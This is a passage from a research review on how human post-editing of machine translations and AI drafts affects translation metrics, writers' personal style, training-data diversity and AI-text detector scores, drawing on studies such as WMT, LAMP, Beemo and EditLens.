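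Newer metrics may be less affected by post-edited references. BLEU and chrF only count matches with the reference, whereas trained metrics are neural networks fitted to people's ratings of earlier translations. In *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds on news translations from WMT 2021. As a stand-in for post-edited text, they replaced the human references with machine translations in which annotators had found no errors. They counted how often each metric ranked two systems in the same order as human judges. With the replacement references, accuracy fell from 74% to 65% for BLEU and from 74% to 61% for chrF, but only from 69% to 68% for COMET, a trained metric. COMET's results varied by language pair, with accuracy rising 5 points for English–German and falling about as much for Chinese–English.

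To check that training was the reason, Vamvas and colleagues fitted Prism, an untrained metric, to human ratings. When they replaced the references with another system's output, Prism's accuracy fell from 77% to 64% before this training and from 77% to 68% after it, so training helped but did not solve the problem. The experiment does not cover what went wrong at WMT 2020, because the replacement references always came from a third system, so neither of the two systems being compared could benefit from its own wording.

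A later study tested the Czech reference itself. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, compared it with three other references for part of the same test set. They measured how well six metrics agreed with human judgements of individual segments, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order as the human scores − pairs in a different order) ÷ all pairs

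The metrics' average τ was 0.129 with the post-edited reference and 0.141, 0.147 and 0.154 with the other three. This means the metrics agreed with people on 56.5% of pairs with the post-edited reference and 57.7% with the reference that gave the highest τ. The drop was largest for BLEU and chrF, while the newer of two COMET versions had a τ of 0.189 with the post-edited reference and 0.191 to 0.195 with the others.

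This difference is small, and ordinary translation errors could explain it rather than machine phrasing, since Zouhar and Bojar also rank the post-edited reference lowest of the four in quality. When professional translators revised that reference again, the average τ rose to 0.154, level with the best unrevised one, so the extra editing seems to have fixed most of the problem, whatever its cause.

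Errors in names are a particular concern. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, put wrong names into references and tested whether metrics would then score a translation lower, as they should. Even the two most robust metrics, both trained, scored the translation higher with the corrupted reference in 23% and 27% of cases. "Endeavour" is a much milder error than a different name, but these results give no reason to think a metric would reliably discount it.

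Post-edits can also go out of date. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) studied about 24,000 English–Hindi post-edits made at Amazon from an older translation system's output. In 55% of segments the post-edit was closer to the old system's output than to a new language model's, and in 24% it was closer to the new model's. They then trained the new model in several ways and scored each version's translations using post-edits as references. The version that improved most in quality checks came last on BLEU, chrF and COMET. A version trained to imitate the post-edits gained 8.4 points on BLEU, but the share of its translations that passed every quality check rose by only 1.8 percentage points.

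COMET did not prevent the error here, though its scores were all close together. The error was partly due to a change in house style. Amazon's current guide calls for everyday borrowings from English, such as a Hindi spelling of "enter", where the post-edits use formal Hindi words. A reference translated from scratch in the old style might also have penalised the best version, but Dhaipule and colleagues had no such reference to compare.

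### References at later WMT contests

Vamvas and colleagues cite WMT's own reports for 2021 and 2022 as evidence that later reference sets also contained traces of machine translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how agencies produced the 2025 references and mentions no such case. Two language models scored those references for quality, but such a check can't rule out post-editing. The 2020 Czech reference was better than every system in the contest, so it would probably have passed.

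The reason for insisting on translation from scratch has also weakened, because human references are often no longer the best translations available. Kim and colleagues found that, in WMT evaluations where annotators marked errors in both human and machine translations, the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Kocmi and colleagues report that in 2025 it was in the top group for 6 of 15 language pairs, and that the Czech reference was in the third group. References are still useful, however. Lavie and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that established reference-based metrics still beat language models at judging individual segments.

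Some researchers therefore post-edit on purpose. In *Beyond Human-Only*, Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024) compared 11 ways of producing translations of WMT 2023 test sets. Editing the best system's output gave translations in the top quality group for both English–German and Chinese–English. They assume, from industry norms, that this editing costs about 60% as much as translating from scratch. Editing a middling system's output closed 98% of the quality gap between that output and a new translation from scratch for English–German, and 91% for Chinese–English.

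The edited texts closely resembled their drafts. Liu and colleagues measured a BLEU score of 81 between the best English–German system's output and its edited version, and 70 for the middling system. The Czech editor changed far more, leaving a score of 41 between draft and reference, but the remaining similarity was enough to rank the wrong system first. The scores are only roughly comparable because the languages and segment lengths differ, but better drafts give editors less reason to change anything and so probably make the bias worse.

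Combining drafts from several systems spreads the bias across those systems but doesn't remove it. For *MMTE* (2024), a test set for translating metaphors into Chinese and Italian, three groups of native speakers edited the output of four systems, and a panel of expert translators chose the best version as the reference. Judging by the results of Popović and colleagues, those four systems are likely to have an advantage on this test over any system that didn't supply a draft.

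## People editing AI drafts to sound like themselves

Translators usually edit to a client's standard and keep what they can of the draft. Someone editing a chatbot's version of their own wedding vows has more reason to change it, because the result should sound like them. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested whether people in this position manage to replace the model's style with their own. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses.

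The researchers recruited 100 people online and kept the 81 who finished and edited at least one draft. Each participant chose six of eight kinds of personal text, such as apologies, wedding vows, thank-you letters and letters of condolence, and listed some details to include in each. Participants then wrote two of the six, picked at random, without help. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the details into a draft of about 150 words, and participants spent at least two minutes editing it. This produced 324 edited drafts and 162 texts written from scratch.

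The amount of editing varied widely. One participant made about 32 word edits per hundred words to a letter apologising for shouting at a friend in a restaurant. They switched it to British spelling, added "(wrongly)" to one sentence and admitted to "causing a bit of a scene". Another made about 9 edits per hundred words to their wedding vows. They changed the opening from "My love" to "My soon to be husband" and replaced a few other words, but kept the promise to share the remote and the memory of "the picnic that turned into a dance". By the software's measure, the letter moved well towards its writer's usual style, while the vows moved slightly away.

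### How software measures a person's style

The software is a style embedding, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts in similar styles get similar lists. Baumler and colleagues used one called LUAR, which produces 512 numbers per text. Its developers trained it on Reddit posts until posts by the same author got more similar lists than posts by different authors. The training included no definition of style, so the numbers may reflect any habit that helps tell authors apart.

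Cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list here is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. If each list is drawn as an arrow, two arrows pointing the same way score 1 and two at right angles score 0. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96.

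To compare groups of texts, Baumler and colleagues use Hedges' g:

g = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

A g of 0.5 means that the two groups' average scores are half a standard deviation apart, where the standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random text from the higher group scores higher than a random text from the lower group about 64% of the time when g is 0.5, and 84% of the time when g is 1.4. This description of g leaves out a small correction for sample size.

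LUAR does capture something about who wrote these texts. For each unaided text, Baumler and colleagues had LUAR rank 81 others by similarity, one of which was by the same person. LUAR ranked that person's text first 45% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing, and did better than five other embeddings.

However, each person also tends to return to the same subjects, so a network trained to recognise authors may learn topics as well as style. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) found that such embeddings do respond to style. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024) found that distances in a version of LUAR track both topic and style, but style more closely. In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) reduced the problem by training an embedding to distinguish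 authors in the same conversation, where topic is less help. Baumler and colleagues repeated their main analyses with this embedding.

### How far editing moved the drafts

*Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, 2026) later recalculated the results from the released texts. Some of its effect sizes differ from the originals, mainly because the original paper doesn't fully specify how it averages similarities across participants. The table shows the original results, the recalculation and the results with the second embedding. In each row, a positive g means the first item scored higher than the second.

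| Comparison | Original g (LUAR) | Recalculated g (LUAR) | Original g (second embedding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the writer's own style: edited text against raw draft | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Closeness to the model's style: edited text against raw draft | −0.41 | −0.63 | −0.55 |
| Edited text: closeness to the writer's own style against closeness to the model's | −1.43 | −1.07 | −2.30 |
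| Similarity between different people's texts: edited against unaided | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| Similarity between different people's texts: edited against raw | −0.69 | −0.59 | −0.66 |
| Edited text: closeness to other people's unaided writing against the writer's own | −0.56 | −1.17 | −0.30 |
| Edited text: closeness to other people's edited text against the writer's own unaided writing | 1.14 | 0.85 | 2.09 |

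Editing moved the drafts from the model's style towards the writer's own, but the edited texts were still much closer to the model's. Different people's edited texts were also more alike than texts written without AI, though less alike than the raw drafts. Every effect went in the same direction in all three sets of results.

Maier and colleagues' figures show how much of the gap in style remained after editing, which effect sizes don't. Raw drafts had an average similarity of 0.498 to one of the participant's unaided texts, and edited drafts had 0.546. The participant's two unaided texts had an average similarity of 0.701 to each other, so editing closed 24% of the gap, or (0.546 − 0.498) ÷ (0.701 − 0.498). Editing brought 241 of the 324 texts closer to the participant's own style and moved 37 further away. The other 46 had exactly the same score, presumably because the participant hadn't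 changed them.

The movement away from the model's style was no greater. In the tasks where personal style mattered most to participants, the texts' average similarity to other drafts by the model was about 0.73 before editing and 0.69 after. The similarity for unaided writing is only about 0.51, so editors closed less than a fifth of the gap.

A machine can do better on this measure without any editing. Maier and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, one of each participant's unaided texts as a sample and had them write the same letters and speeches. The models' drafts closed 71% to 75% of the gap to the participant's other unaided text. The comparison is uneven because the human editors had to start from a draft made without a sample. Still, text written entirely by a machine can come close to a person's style on LUAR, so a high score doesn't prove that the machine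 artifacts are gone. The result also fits the experiment with GPT-5 translations, in which a better prompt changed the vocabulary more than editing did.

### Different edits, the same leftovers

The last two rows of the table help to explain why the edited texts stayed so uniform. Edited texts were closer to the editor's own unaided writing than to other people's. The edits were therefore at least partly individual, since only making the drafts sound more human in general would have moved them about equally towards everyone's writing. But each edited text was even closer to other people's edited texts than to the editor's own unaided writing, because participants left many of the same things in place even though they changed different things.

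Recruiting more editors therefore adds variety to a training set without removing what the drafts have in common. If a thousand people each edit one draft, the collection will contain their individual habits, but any shared feature that none of them thought to change will still appear in every text.

"Exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared 20 to 50 times in the model's drafts and at most once in the unaided texts, which contained about a third as many words. Participants had some 15 to 30 chances to remove each word and removed each one only twice, which closed about a tenth of the gap between the drafts and the unaided texts. None of these words is wrong, so editors had little reason to remove them.

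Participants paid more attention to features known as signs of AI writing. They removed 23% of the 254 em dashes in the drafts and every instance of "dive" and "endeavor", though these words were rare. Their edits made contractions five times as common. Other changes were a matter of taste, such as replacing "assistance" with "help" or "cozy" with "comfortable". Some participants cut flowery phrases, while others added clichés of their own. Participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, for example by changing a Zoom call to a WhatsApp call.

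Some of the most effective edits introduced mistakes. One participant added two lines containing the typo "anotjer" and no spaces after the commas, and the text's similarity to their own writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected the errors, the similarity dropped to 0.70. This participant also left out the spaces after commas when writing unaided, so the omission was a personal habit. Across the study, edited texts were less grammatical than the drafts but more grammatical than unaided writing. Correcting spelling and punctuation before training on such text will therefore remove some of the personal style that the editors restored.

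### What the editors noticed

After each task, participants rated how well the text captured their own voice. They rated the edited versions above the raw drafts (g = 0.56) and about the same as the texts they had written unaided (g = 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.19). When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 participants chose editing a draft, 20 chose writing alone and 3 chose using the draft unedited.

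The participants' ratings correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores (0.244), which account for about 6% of the variation in a participant's ratings. Baumler and colleagues suggest that participants may have missed some of the model's habits, or noticed them and not cared. Participants may also have relied on well-known signs such as em dashes.

Fluent drafts probably make this worse. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers revising scientific abstracts changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-generated abstracts than in human-written ones. The difference came mostly from the text's readability, not from the researchers' beliefs about AI. Researchers with doctorates, however, changed the AI-generated abstracts more. The study suggests that less experienced writers take fluency as a sign of quality. There is no equivalent expertise for wedding vows, because only the writer can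 judge what sounds like them.

Asking editors whether a text now sounds like them is not enough to check training data. They may sincerely say yes, but their answer is weak evidence of what remains of the AI draft.

### How well the study holds up

Participants edited some kinds of text and wrote other kinds unaided, so an edited apology might differ from an unaided birthday speech simply because it is an apology. Baumler and colleagues note that this could make edited text look less personal than it is. But the model drafts they compared the edited texts with were for the same kinds of task as the unaided texts, so the mismatch affects both comparisons. The 24% figure also accounts for the mismatch, because the two unaided texts behind the 0.701 themselves came from different tasks.

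Two short texts give limited evidence of a person's style. This should matter less for averages over 81 people than for judgements about one person, and it may be one reason the ratings and scores agree only loosely.

The letters were also fictional. The researchers asked participants to invent the details, and nobody was going to receive the apologies or hear the vows. People might well work harder on vows they will have to read aloud, so the study may understate how much people edit. But it also excluded everyone who never edited a draft, and some chatbot users surely send drafts unchanged, so the exclusion would make the study overstate editing. The study gives no way to tell which bias is larger.

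The hardest question is whether an embedding measures what writers mean by style. With the second embedding, which depends less on topic, the evidence that edits were individual weakened from −0.56 to −0.30, so some of the individuality may have been in what people wrote about. The evidence that edited texts shared leftover traces of the model got stronger. The two embeddings also gave opposite results for small groups. With LUAR, the raw drafts were less like the writing of 10 white participants than that of 23 Hispanic or non-white participants, while with the second embedding they were more like it. Neither embedding seems reliable for groups this small. The word counts, which don't depend on any embedding, also show that the model's habits remained after editing.

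### Rewarding people for originality

The participants were not competing with anyone or trying to please a reader. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether a reward changes the outcome. In one experiment, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 people wrote pitches of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of each group worked alone, and half had GPT-5 mini in a chat window beside the text. This setup is looser than post-editing because people could ask for new drafts or ignore the model after one question. However, among those with AI, 91% of the story writers and 83% of the pitch writers asked for at least one complete draft.

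The researchers promised some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality. They then measured how similar each text was to the others in its group, using seven embeddings. Among people with AI, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches than those rewarded for quality on six of the seven embeddings. Their stories were also more varied on most embeddings, but the differences were not significant.

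Jo and Raghavan also report how much of the sameness of the model's first drafts remained in the submitted texts, which lets us calculate how much of the gap between those drafts and unaided pitches people closed. On a popular general-purpose embedding, people rewarded for quality closed 32% of the gap, and those rewarded for originality closed 81%. On the style embedding by Wegmann and colleagues, also used as a check in the study of personal letters, the figures were about 59% and 69%, a difference well within the margin of error. The reward seems to have changed what people said more than how they said it. Rewarding originality would therefore help with a training set that lacks variety of content, but less with one full of machine phrasing.

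The experiment compares two goals, not two levels of motivation. The quality rubric rewarded pitches for covering the camera's specifications, which pushed everyone towards the same facts. People working without AI also wrote more varied pitches when rewarded for originality, as measured by three of the seven embeddings. The reward's additional effect on people using AI was statistically significant on three embeddings, but not on the style embedding.

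Part of the effect came from writers keeping less of the model's text. In the median pitch, 87% of three-word sequences came from the model when writers were rewarded for quality, compared with 67% when they were rewarded for originality. Among the story writers, those who kept little AI text generally wrote stories about as varied as those of people working alone, but they chose how much to keep, so they may have been more original writers anyway. The amount kept may not explain the whole effect. When Jo and Raghavan split the pitch writers into those who kept more and those who kept less, the reward for originality was associated with more variety in both halves. The comparison is imperfect, because people rewarded for quality kept more overall.

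A language model scored more original texts somewhat lower on technical quality. Participants with more experience of AI writing tools tended to keep more of the model's text, so familiarity alone doesn't seem to make people better at removing it.

The personal letters also hint that motivation affects how much of the model's style people remove. When participants rated the importance of personal style below the maximum, their edits reduced similarity to the model's style only about half as much as when they gave it the top rating. Their texts still moved towards their own style by a similar amount, as far as the study could tell. This analysis was unplanned.

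### Where the person comes in

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, varied which steps of writing a story people did. Each story went through planning, writing, and two rounds of reviewing and revising, with each of the six steps done by a different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo, by now an old model. For some stories, people did every step, and for others, the model did. For the rest, people did only one kind of job and the model did everything else. In total, 333 people contributed to 427 stories.

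Diversity here is 1 minus the average similarity between stories written from the same prompt. All-human chains averaged 0.53 and all-AI chains 0.19. For the final versions of the mixed chains, the results were:

| What people did | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Revised the model's drafts | 0.401 |
| Wrote the plan | 0.358 |
| Wrote the first draft | 0.278 |
| Reviewed the drafts | 0.214 |

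All four mixed chains remained below the all-human chains. Revising is the closest to post-editing, and it added the most variety. But Li and colleagues told revisers to add their own creativity, which post-editing instructions usually don't do. Human revisers often dropped or transformed parts of the plot. Their stories had the lowest average creativity rating of the four, although the differences between the mixed chains were not significant.

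The comparison between planning and writing is more informative about whether the amount of human work matters. Writers produced the whole first draft, while planners wrote none of the story's sentences. The first drafts in the two conditions were about equally varied, but after two rounds of AI revision the stories with human plans were clearly more varied. The model kept most of the planned events and reworded the rest. Reviewers stepped in twice but made almost no difference because the model largely ignored their advice.

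Whether the person or the model writes first also matters in other settings. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) studied people who write an essay and then have a model edit it. The model's edits moved the essays far from the original drafts and from the revisions people would have made themselves, which were smaller and varied in direction. In *PeerPen* (2026), a small study of a writing aid for online mental health support, several people who edited text supplied by the system described themselves as proofreaders rather than authors. One said it would have worked better for the person to write and the AI to refine. That order might well feel more like authorship, but the essay study suggests it would not protect the person's wording.

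The amount of editing is a poor guide on its own. In the personal letters, the number of characters changed correlated at only 0.317 with movement towards the writer's own style, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. In the story chains, the amount of editing mattered less than whether a model rewrote the text after the person had finished. Motivation is harder to separate from the amount of editing, because people who wanted to be original also kept less of the model's text.

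The story study, however, measured variety of meaning, not style. GPT-4 Turbo wrote every sentence in the chains with human plans. A training set built this way could contain many different plots, all told in the model's phrasing.

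## Professional writers' edits of AI prose, and whether detectors still flag it

Professional writers might remove more of a machine's style than the lay writers who edited their own letters and vows. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph. The researchers released the drafts and edits as the LAMP dataset (Language model Authored, Manually Polished).

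The researchers derived the instruction for each draft from a published paragraph, usually from fiction in the *New Yorker*, so every draft has a human-written counterpart. The prompt also told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language, so the faults the writers found remained despite that instruction.

In a pilot study, eight writers described the faults in their own words, and the researchers grouped the resulting 50 labels into seven categories. In the full dataset, awkward word choice and phrasing accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, needless exposition for 18% and cliché for 17%. Purple prose (overwrought writing), lack of specific detail and inconsistent tenses made up the rest. The shares were similar for all three models.

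One draft contained the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One writer labelled it a cliché and cut it to "The numbers stared back". Another also called it a cliché but replaced it with an image of the numbers barrelling over one another. A third labelled it needless exposition and deleted it.

Disagreements like this were common. Three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, averaging 9.4, 6.3 and 6.0 edits per paragraph. The passages they marked overlapped by 57% on average, or by 23% counting only edits in the same category. As with the personal letters, different editors put different things into the text.

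Most edits (74%) replaced a passage, while 18% deleted one and 8% added one. Software classified about 70% of the replacements and additions as keeping the original meaning, though the researchers admit that the cut-off is fairly arbitrary. Other edits changed the content, sometimes by adding information that wasn't in the draft. For example, one writer replaced "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them" with "time to think of what to say", and then added what the character hadn't yet told the others.

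### Stock phrases across many paragraphs

Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared the raw drafts with the published originals. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the drafts, and phrases such as "sense of" and "mix of" were common in them but rare or absent in the originals. The drafts also overused some grammatical patterns. One produces phrases like "a mix of pride and" and "a sense of wonder and", and another produces "the fabric of daily life" and "a moment of genuine connection".

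The writers edited 54% of the phrases that followed the first pattern and 27% of those that followed the second. If human writing has almost no such phrases, and every edit removed the pattern, editing closed between a quarter and just over half of the gap between AI and human writing on these patterns. Lay editors closed about a tenth of the gap for words like "exploring", although the texts and measures differ. At least one writer noticed a habit across drafts and told the researchers by email that the models kept putting "seem to" before verbs, which is grammatical but inelegant.

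### How experts ranked the versions

Twelve of the writers then ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the raw draft, a professional's edit and a machine edit. They did not know how each version had been produced, and no one judged a paragraph they had seen before. For the machine edit, the model that had written the draft rewrote its weak passages, guided by examples of the writers' edits. The model chose those passages itself in half the paragraphs, and a writer had marked them in the other half. Three people ranked each set, and the table shows the average ranks, where 1 is best.

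| Who chose the passages for the machine edit | Raw draft | Writer's edit | Machine edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 2.55 | 1.47 | 1.99 |
| A writer | 2.47 | 1.53 | 1.99 |

The writer's edit came first 65% of the time, and the raw draft came last 60% of the time. Machine edits ranked about halfway between. Telling the model where the faults were made no difference to the average rank of its edits, so the difficulty seems to be in the rewriting. The models were good at simplifying purple prose but mostly failed to supply missing detail.

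The judges came from the same group of writers who had learned the seven categories of fault and spent weeks editing them out, so they may have been especially sensitive to them. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.505 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment shows that professional editing improves a draft, but the judges didn't rank the published originals, so it can't show how much of the gap in quality between the drafts and the originals editing closes.

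### Reward models trained on the edits

A reward model scores text, and developers can use the scores to choose between outputs or to train another model. In a follow-up, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of raw and edited paragraphs from LAMP, along with the writers' scores for both versions. They tested the models on 4,729 judgements about which of two texts is better written.

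The best reward model agreed with 74% of the judgements. GPT-4o agreed with 41%, which is worse than guessing, largely because it tended to prefer machine writing to human writing. When the researchers applied a writer's edits one at a time, each edit raised the median score the reward model gave by 0.2 on a ten-point scale, although it was trained only on unedited and fully edited paragraphs.

In one set of pairs, each with a human text and a machine text, the reward model chose the human text 99.8% of the time. Its training data included no text written from scratch, so the faults that the writers removed from drafts must be related to features that separate machine writing from human writing more generally. On pairs of human texts, its choices matched the experts' only 67% of the time.

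The edited paragraphs also limited what the model could learn. Chakrabarty and colleagues write that it "doesn't fully know how to reward higher-quality human writing", because its best examples were edited machine drafts. They added 100 paragraphs by prize-winning authors, scored at 10, and 80 by writing students who had published in literary magazines, scored at 7.5. The retrained model gave prize-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and language models working from short prompts 4.8 to 6.6. Part of that gap reflects the scores the researchers chose for the human paragraphs. The limitation matters for anyone training on edits, because a pair of raw and edited paragraphs shows a model which of the two is better but gives it little information about writing that is better than the edited version.

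The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to edit as the writers had. A fine-tuned model produced 20 edits of each of 100 new drafts. Nine professional writers then ranked each draft against two of its edits, one picked at random and the one with the highest reward score. The drafts had an average rank of 2.26, the random edits 2.09 and the highest-scoring edits 1.58, so most of the improvement came from selecting a good edit. The random edits had also been through some selection, because the researchers had already discarded edits that scored below the draft.

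### What a detector score shows

Expert rankings measure quality, while AI detectors roughly measure the statistical traces that a machine leaves in text. Some detectors use a language model to calculate how predictable a text is, since machines tend to choose more probable words than people do. Others are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine text.

If a text's detector score falls after a person edits it, the text may have become more like human writing, or it may have become less like the machine text the detector was trained on without becoming more like human writing. A classifier trained only on unedited machine drafts and text people wrote from scratch still has to put an edited draft into one of those two groups, so its classification may mean very little.

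Detector scores can also change for reasons unrelated to who wrote the text. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers of English, before and after professional editing. One author works at the company that did the editing. Among manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before AI drafts were common, the classifier MAGE wrongly flagged 16.7% before editing and 7.6% after. Fast-DetectGPT, a detector based on predictability, wrongly flagged 25.2% before editing and 31.6% after. Neither change can be explained by machine origin, because both versions were human writing.

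Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, found a similar conflict in AI-generated Russian texts. When the same models got differently worded instructions for the same tasks, three measures of machine-likeness fell and a fourth rose.

Two comparisons can test whether editing has made a draft human-like by a detector's measure. If it has, the detector should be unable to tell edited text from human text, and it should separate edited text from raw drafts about as well as it separates human text from raw drafts.

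### Expert edits in Beemo

*Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) provides the texts for both comparisons. For each of 2,187 prompts, it has a human-written answer, an answer from one of ten open models, and an expert's edit of the model's answer. The 25 editors checked facts and improved style, coherence and fluency. The researchers recommended changing 20% to 40% of each answer, but by their measure the editors changed 70% on average. Some editors said that rewriting whole sections worked better. Editors could skip answers that needed no changes or far too many, and the researchers left the skipped answers out of the dataset.

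The researchers report each detector's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen text from the more machine-like group gets a higher score than one from the other group. Guessing gives 50%. The last column below shows how much of the detector's advantage over guessing disappears when edited answers replace raw ones:

advantage lost = (human against raw − human against edited) ÷ (human against raw − 50)

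| Detector | Human against raw | Human against edited | Edited against raw | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (reversed) | 89.6 | 82.3 | 68.0 | 19% |
| Log probability | 87.8 | 78.0 | 68.7 | 26% |
| Binoculars | 83.9 | 61.2 | 76.8 | 67% |
| MAGE | 73.7 | 64.1 | 60.9 | 41% |
| AIGC MPU | 70.5 | 50.7 | 70.4 | 97% |

Entropy measures how spread out a language model's predictions are for each next word, and log probability measures how much probability the model gives to the words that appear. Both were computed with Qwen2-7B. Binoculars compares the predictions of two models, and MAGE and AIGC MPU are trained classifiers. The table shows entropy with its direction reversed, because its original AUROC for human against raw answers was 10.4%, meaning it ranked about 90% of pairs in the wrong order. Reversing it gives an AUROC of 89.6%, though Artemova and colleagues describe entropy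 as no better than guessing because of the original figure.

Edited answers pass both tests for human-like text when AIGC MPU is the detector. It couldn't distinguish them from human answers, and it separated them from raw drafts as well as it separated human answers from raw drafts. However, AIGC MPU was a fairly weak detector to begin with, and the two strongest measures in the table still separated edited answers from human ones well. The paper's conclusion that expert editing "evades MGT detection" (machine-generated text detection) therefore holds for only some detectors.

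Length may explain part of what remained. Human answers averaged 153 tokens, raw answers 216 and edited answers 184, so editing removed about half of the extra length. Words in a longer answer are often easier to predict because there is more context, which could make the edited answers look more machine-like on the two predictability measures. Some of the decline in MAGE's scores on Beemo may be a response to polish, since Park and colleagues found that professional editing lowers MAGE's scores even for human manuscripts.

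Beemo also includes AI edits of the same raw answers. Binoculars separated answers edited by GPT-4o from human answers with an AUROC of 78%, compared with 61% for expert edits. The experts therefore removed more of what Binoculars measures than GPT-4o did. All the drafts came from older models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and none of the detectors was commercial, so the numbers may not hold for current systems.

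### Finding the machine's words in an edited text

A detector trained on edited drafts avoids the problem of unfamiliar text. Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) built *LLMTrace*, a collection of English and Russian texts in which the machine-written stretches are marked. For one part, people edited AI texts by hand, and software compared each edited text with its draft to find the stretches the editor had kept. For the other mixed texts, a model filled gaps in human writing or continued it.

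The researchers trained two detectors to locate the AI stretches and scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the right stretches and marks fewer wrong ones. A stretch counts as found if its overlap with the detector's marking is at least half the length the two cover together.

| Kind of mixed text | Larger detector | Smaller detector |
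|---|---|---|
| Human text with gaps filled by AI | 0.838 | 0.826 |
| Human text continued by AI | 0.855 | 0.788 |
| AI text edited by hand | 0.733 | 0.656 |

Hand-edited AI text was the hardest for both detectors. They had trained on such text, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't fully explain the difficulty. Tolstykh and colleagues conclude that human edits disrupt the statistical patterns that detectors rely on. The boundaries between human and machine text may also be harder to find, because an editor can change a few words mid-sentence, while a model filling a gap writes whole sentences. Still, the larger detector scored 0.733, so it found much of the remaining machine text.

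### Scores for the degree of editing

Other detectors estimate how much AI has changed a text. They can be misleading when a person has edited AI prose, because most are trained on the opposite case, text that a person wrote and an AI edited. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) had language models edit human texts written before 2022, using 303 different prompts, and trained a detector to predict how much each text had changed. Most of the authors work at Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection. EditLens was 94.0% accurate at distinguishing human text from text that AI had written or edited, and 90.2% accurate when it also had to separate AI-edited text from fully AI-generated text.

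The score has a clear meaning for an AI-edited essay because it can be measured against the human original. An edited AI draft has no human original, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of the machine's text is left. The two kinds of editing also leave different traces. AI editing adds words typical of AI prose to human writing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text. A person editing an AI draft has to notice such words and remove them. Some newer detectors, such as the one in *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026), are designed to identify the original writer and the editor separately.

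Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, trained a similar detector on the EditLens data and then tested it on human edits of AI text. It scores each word, and the score for a whole text is:

AI editing score = share of words affected by AI × average strength of the AI's changes to those words

After professional writers edited the LAMP paragraphs, the detector's score fell in 96.8% of them, by 0.192 on average. After experts edited the Beemo answers, it fell in 66.5%, by 0.070 on average. With a version of the detector also trained on fully AI-generated text, the score fell in 78.0% of the LAMP paragraphs and 70.4% of the Beemo answers. The LAMP writers looked for stylistic faults, while the Beemo editors also had to correct facts and formatting, which may be why the first version's score fell more after the LAMP edits.

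In LAMP, larger edits were associated with larger drops in score. The average score fell by 0.309 in the passages that the writers marked and by 0.106 in the rest of the text, which they left unchanged. The unchanged words were still machine-written, but their scores depend on the words around them. A drop in score can therefore exaggerate how much machine text an editor has removed.

Bao and colleagues also checked whether human editing alone changes the score, using 86 sets of essays that people had written and then revised. The average score was 0.0109 both before and after revision, compared with 0.594 for versions edited by AI. This shows that human revision does not make human text look machine-edited to this detector. The test can't rule out that human editing lowers scores regardless of where the text came from, because these scores were already near zero.

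### What readers prefer and what detectors find

Detectors can still flag text that experts prefer. In the follow-up study of writing quality, Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether Pangram's commercial detector could pick the better of two texts by choosing the less machine-like one. It was right every time on a set of pairs that matched a human text with a machine text, but only 56.5% of the time on pairs from LAMP. It should have done much better if it had scored the writers' edits as human and the raw drafts as machine text, so it probably gave many of the edited and raw versions similar scores. This is rough evidence, because some LAMP pairs compare two machine versions and the experts didn't always prefer the writer's edit. MixDetect's score, by contrast, fell in nearly every LAMP paragraph, so a developer who filters training data with a detector could keep or discard the same edited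 text depending on the detector.

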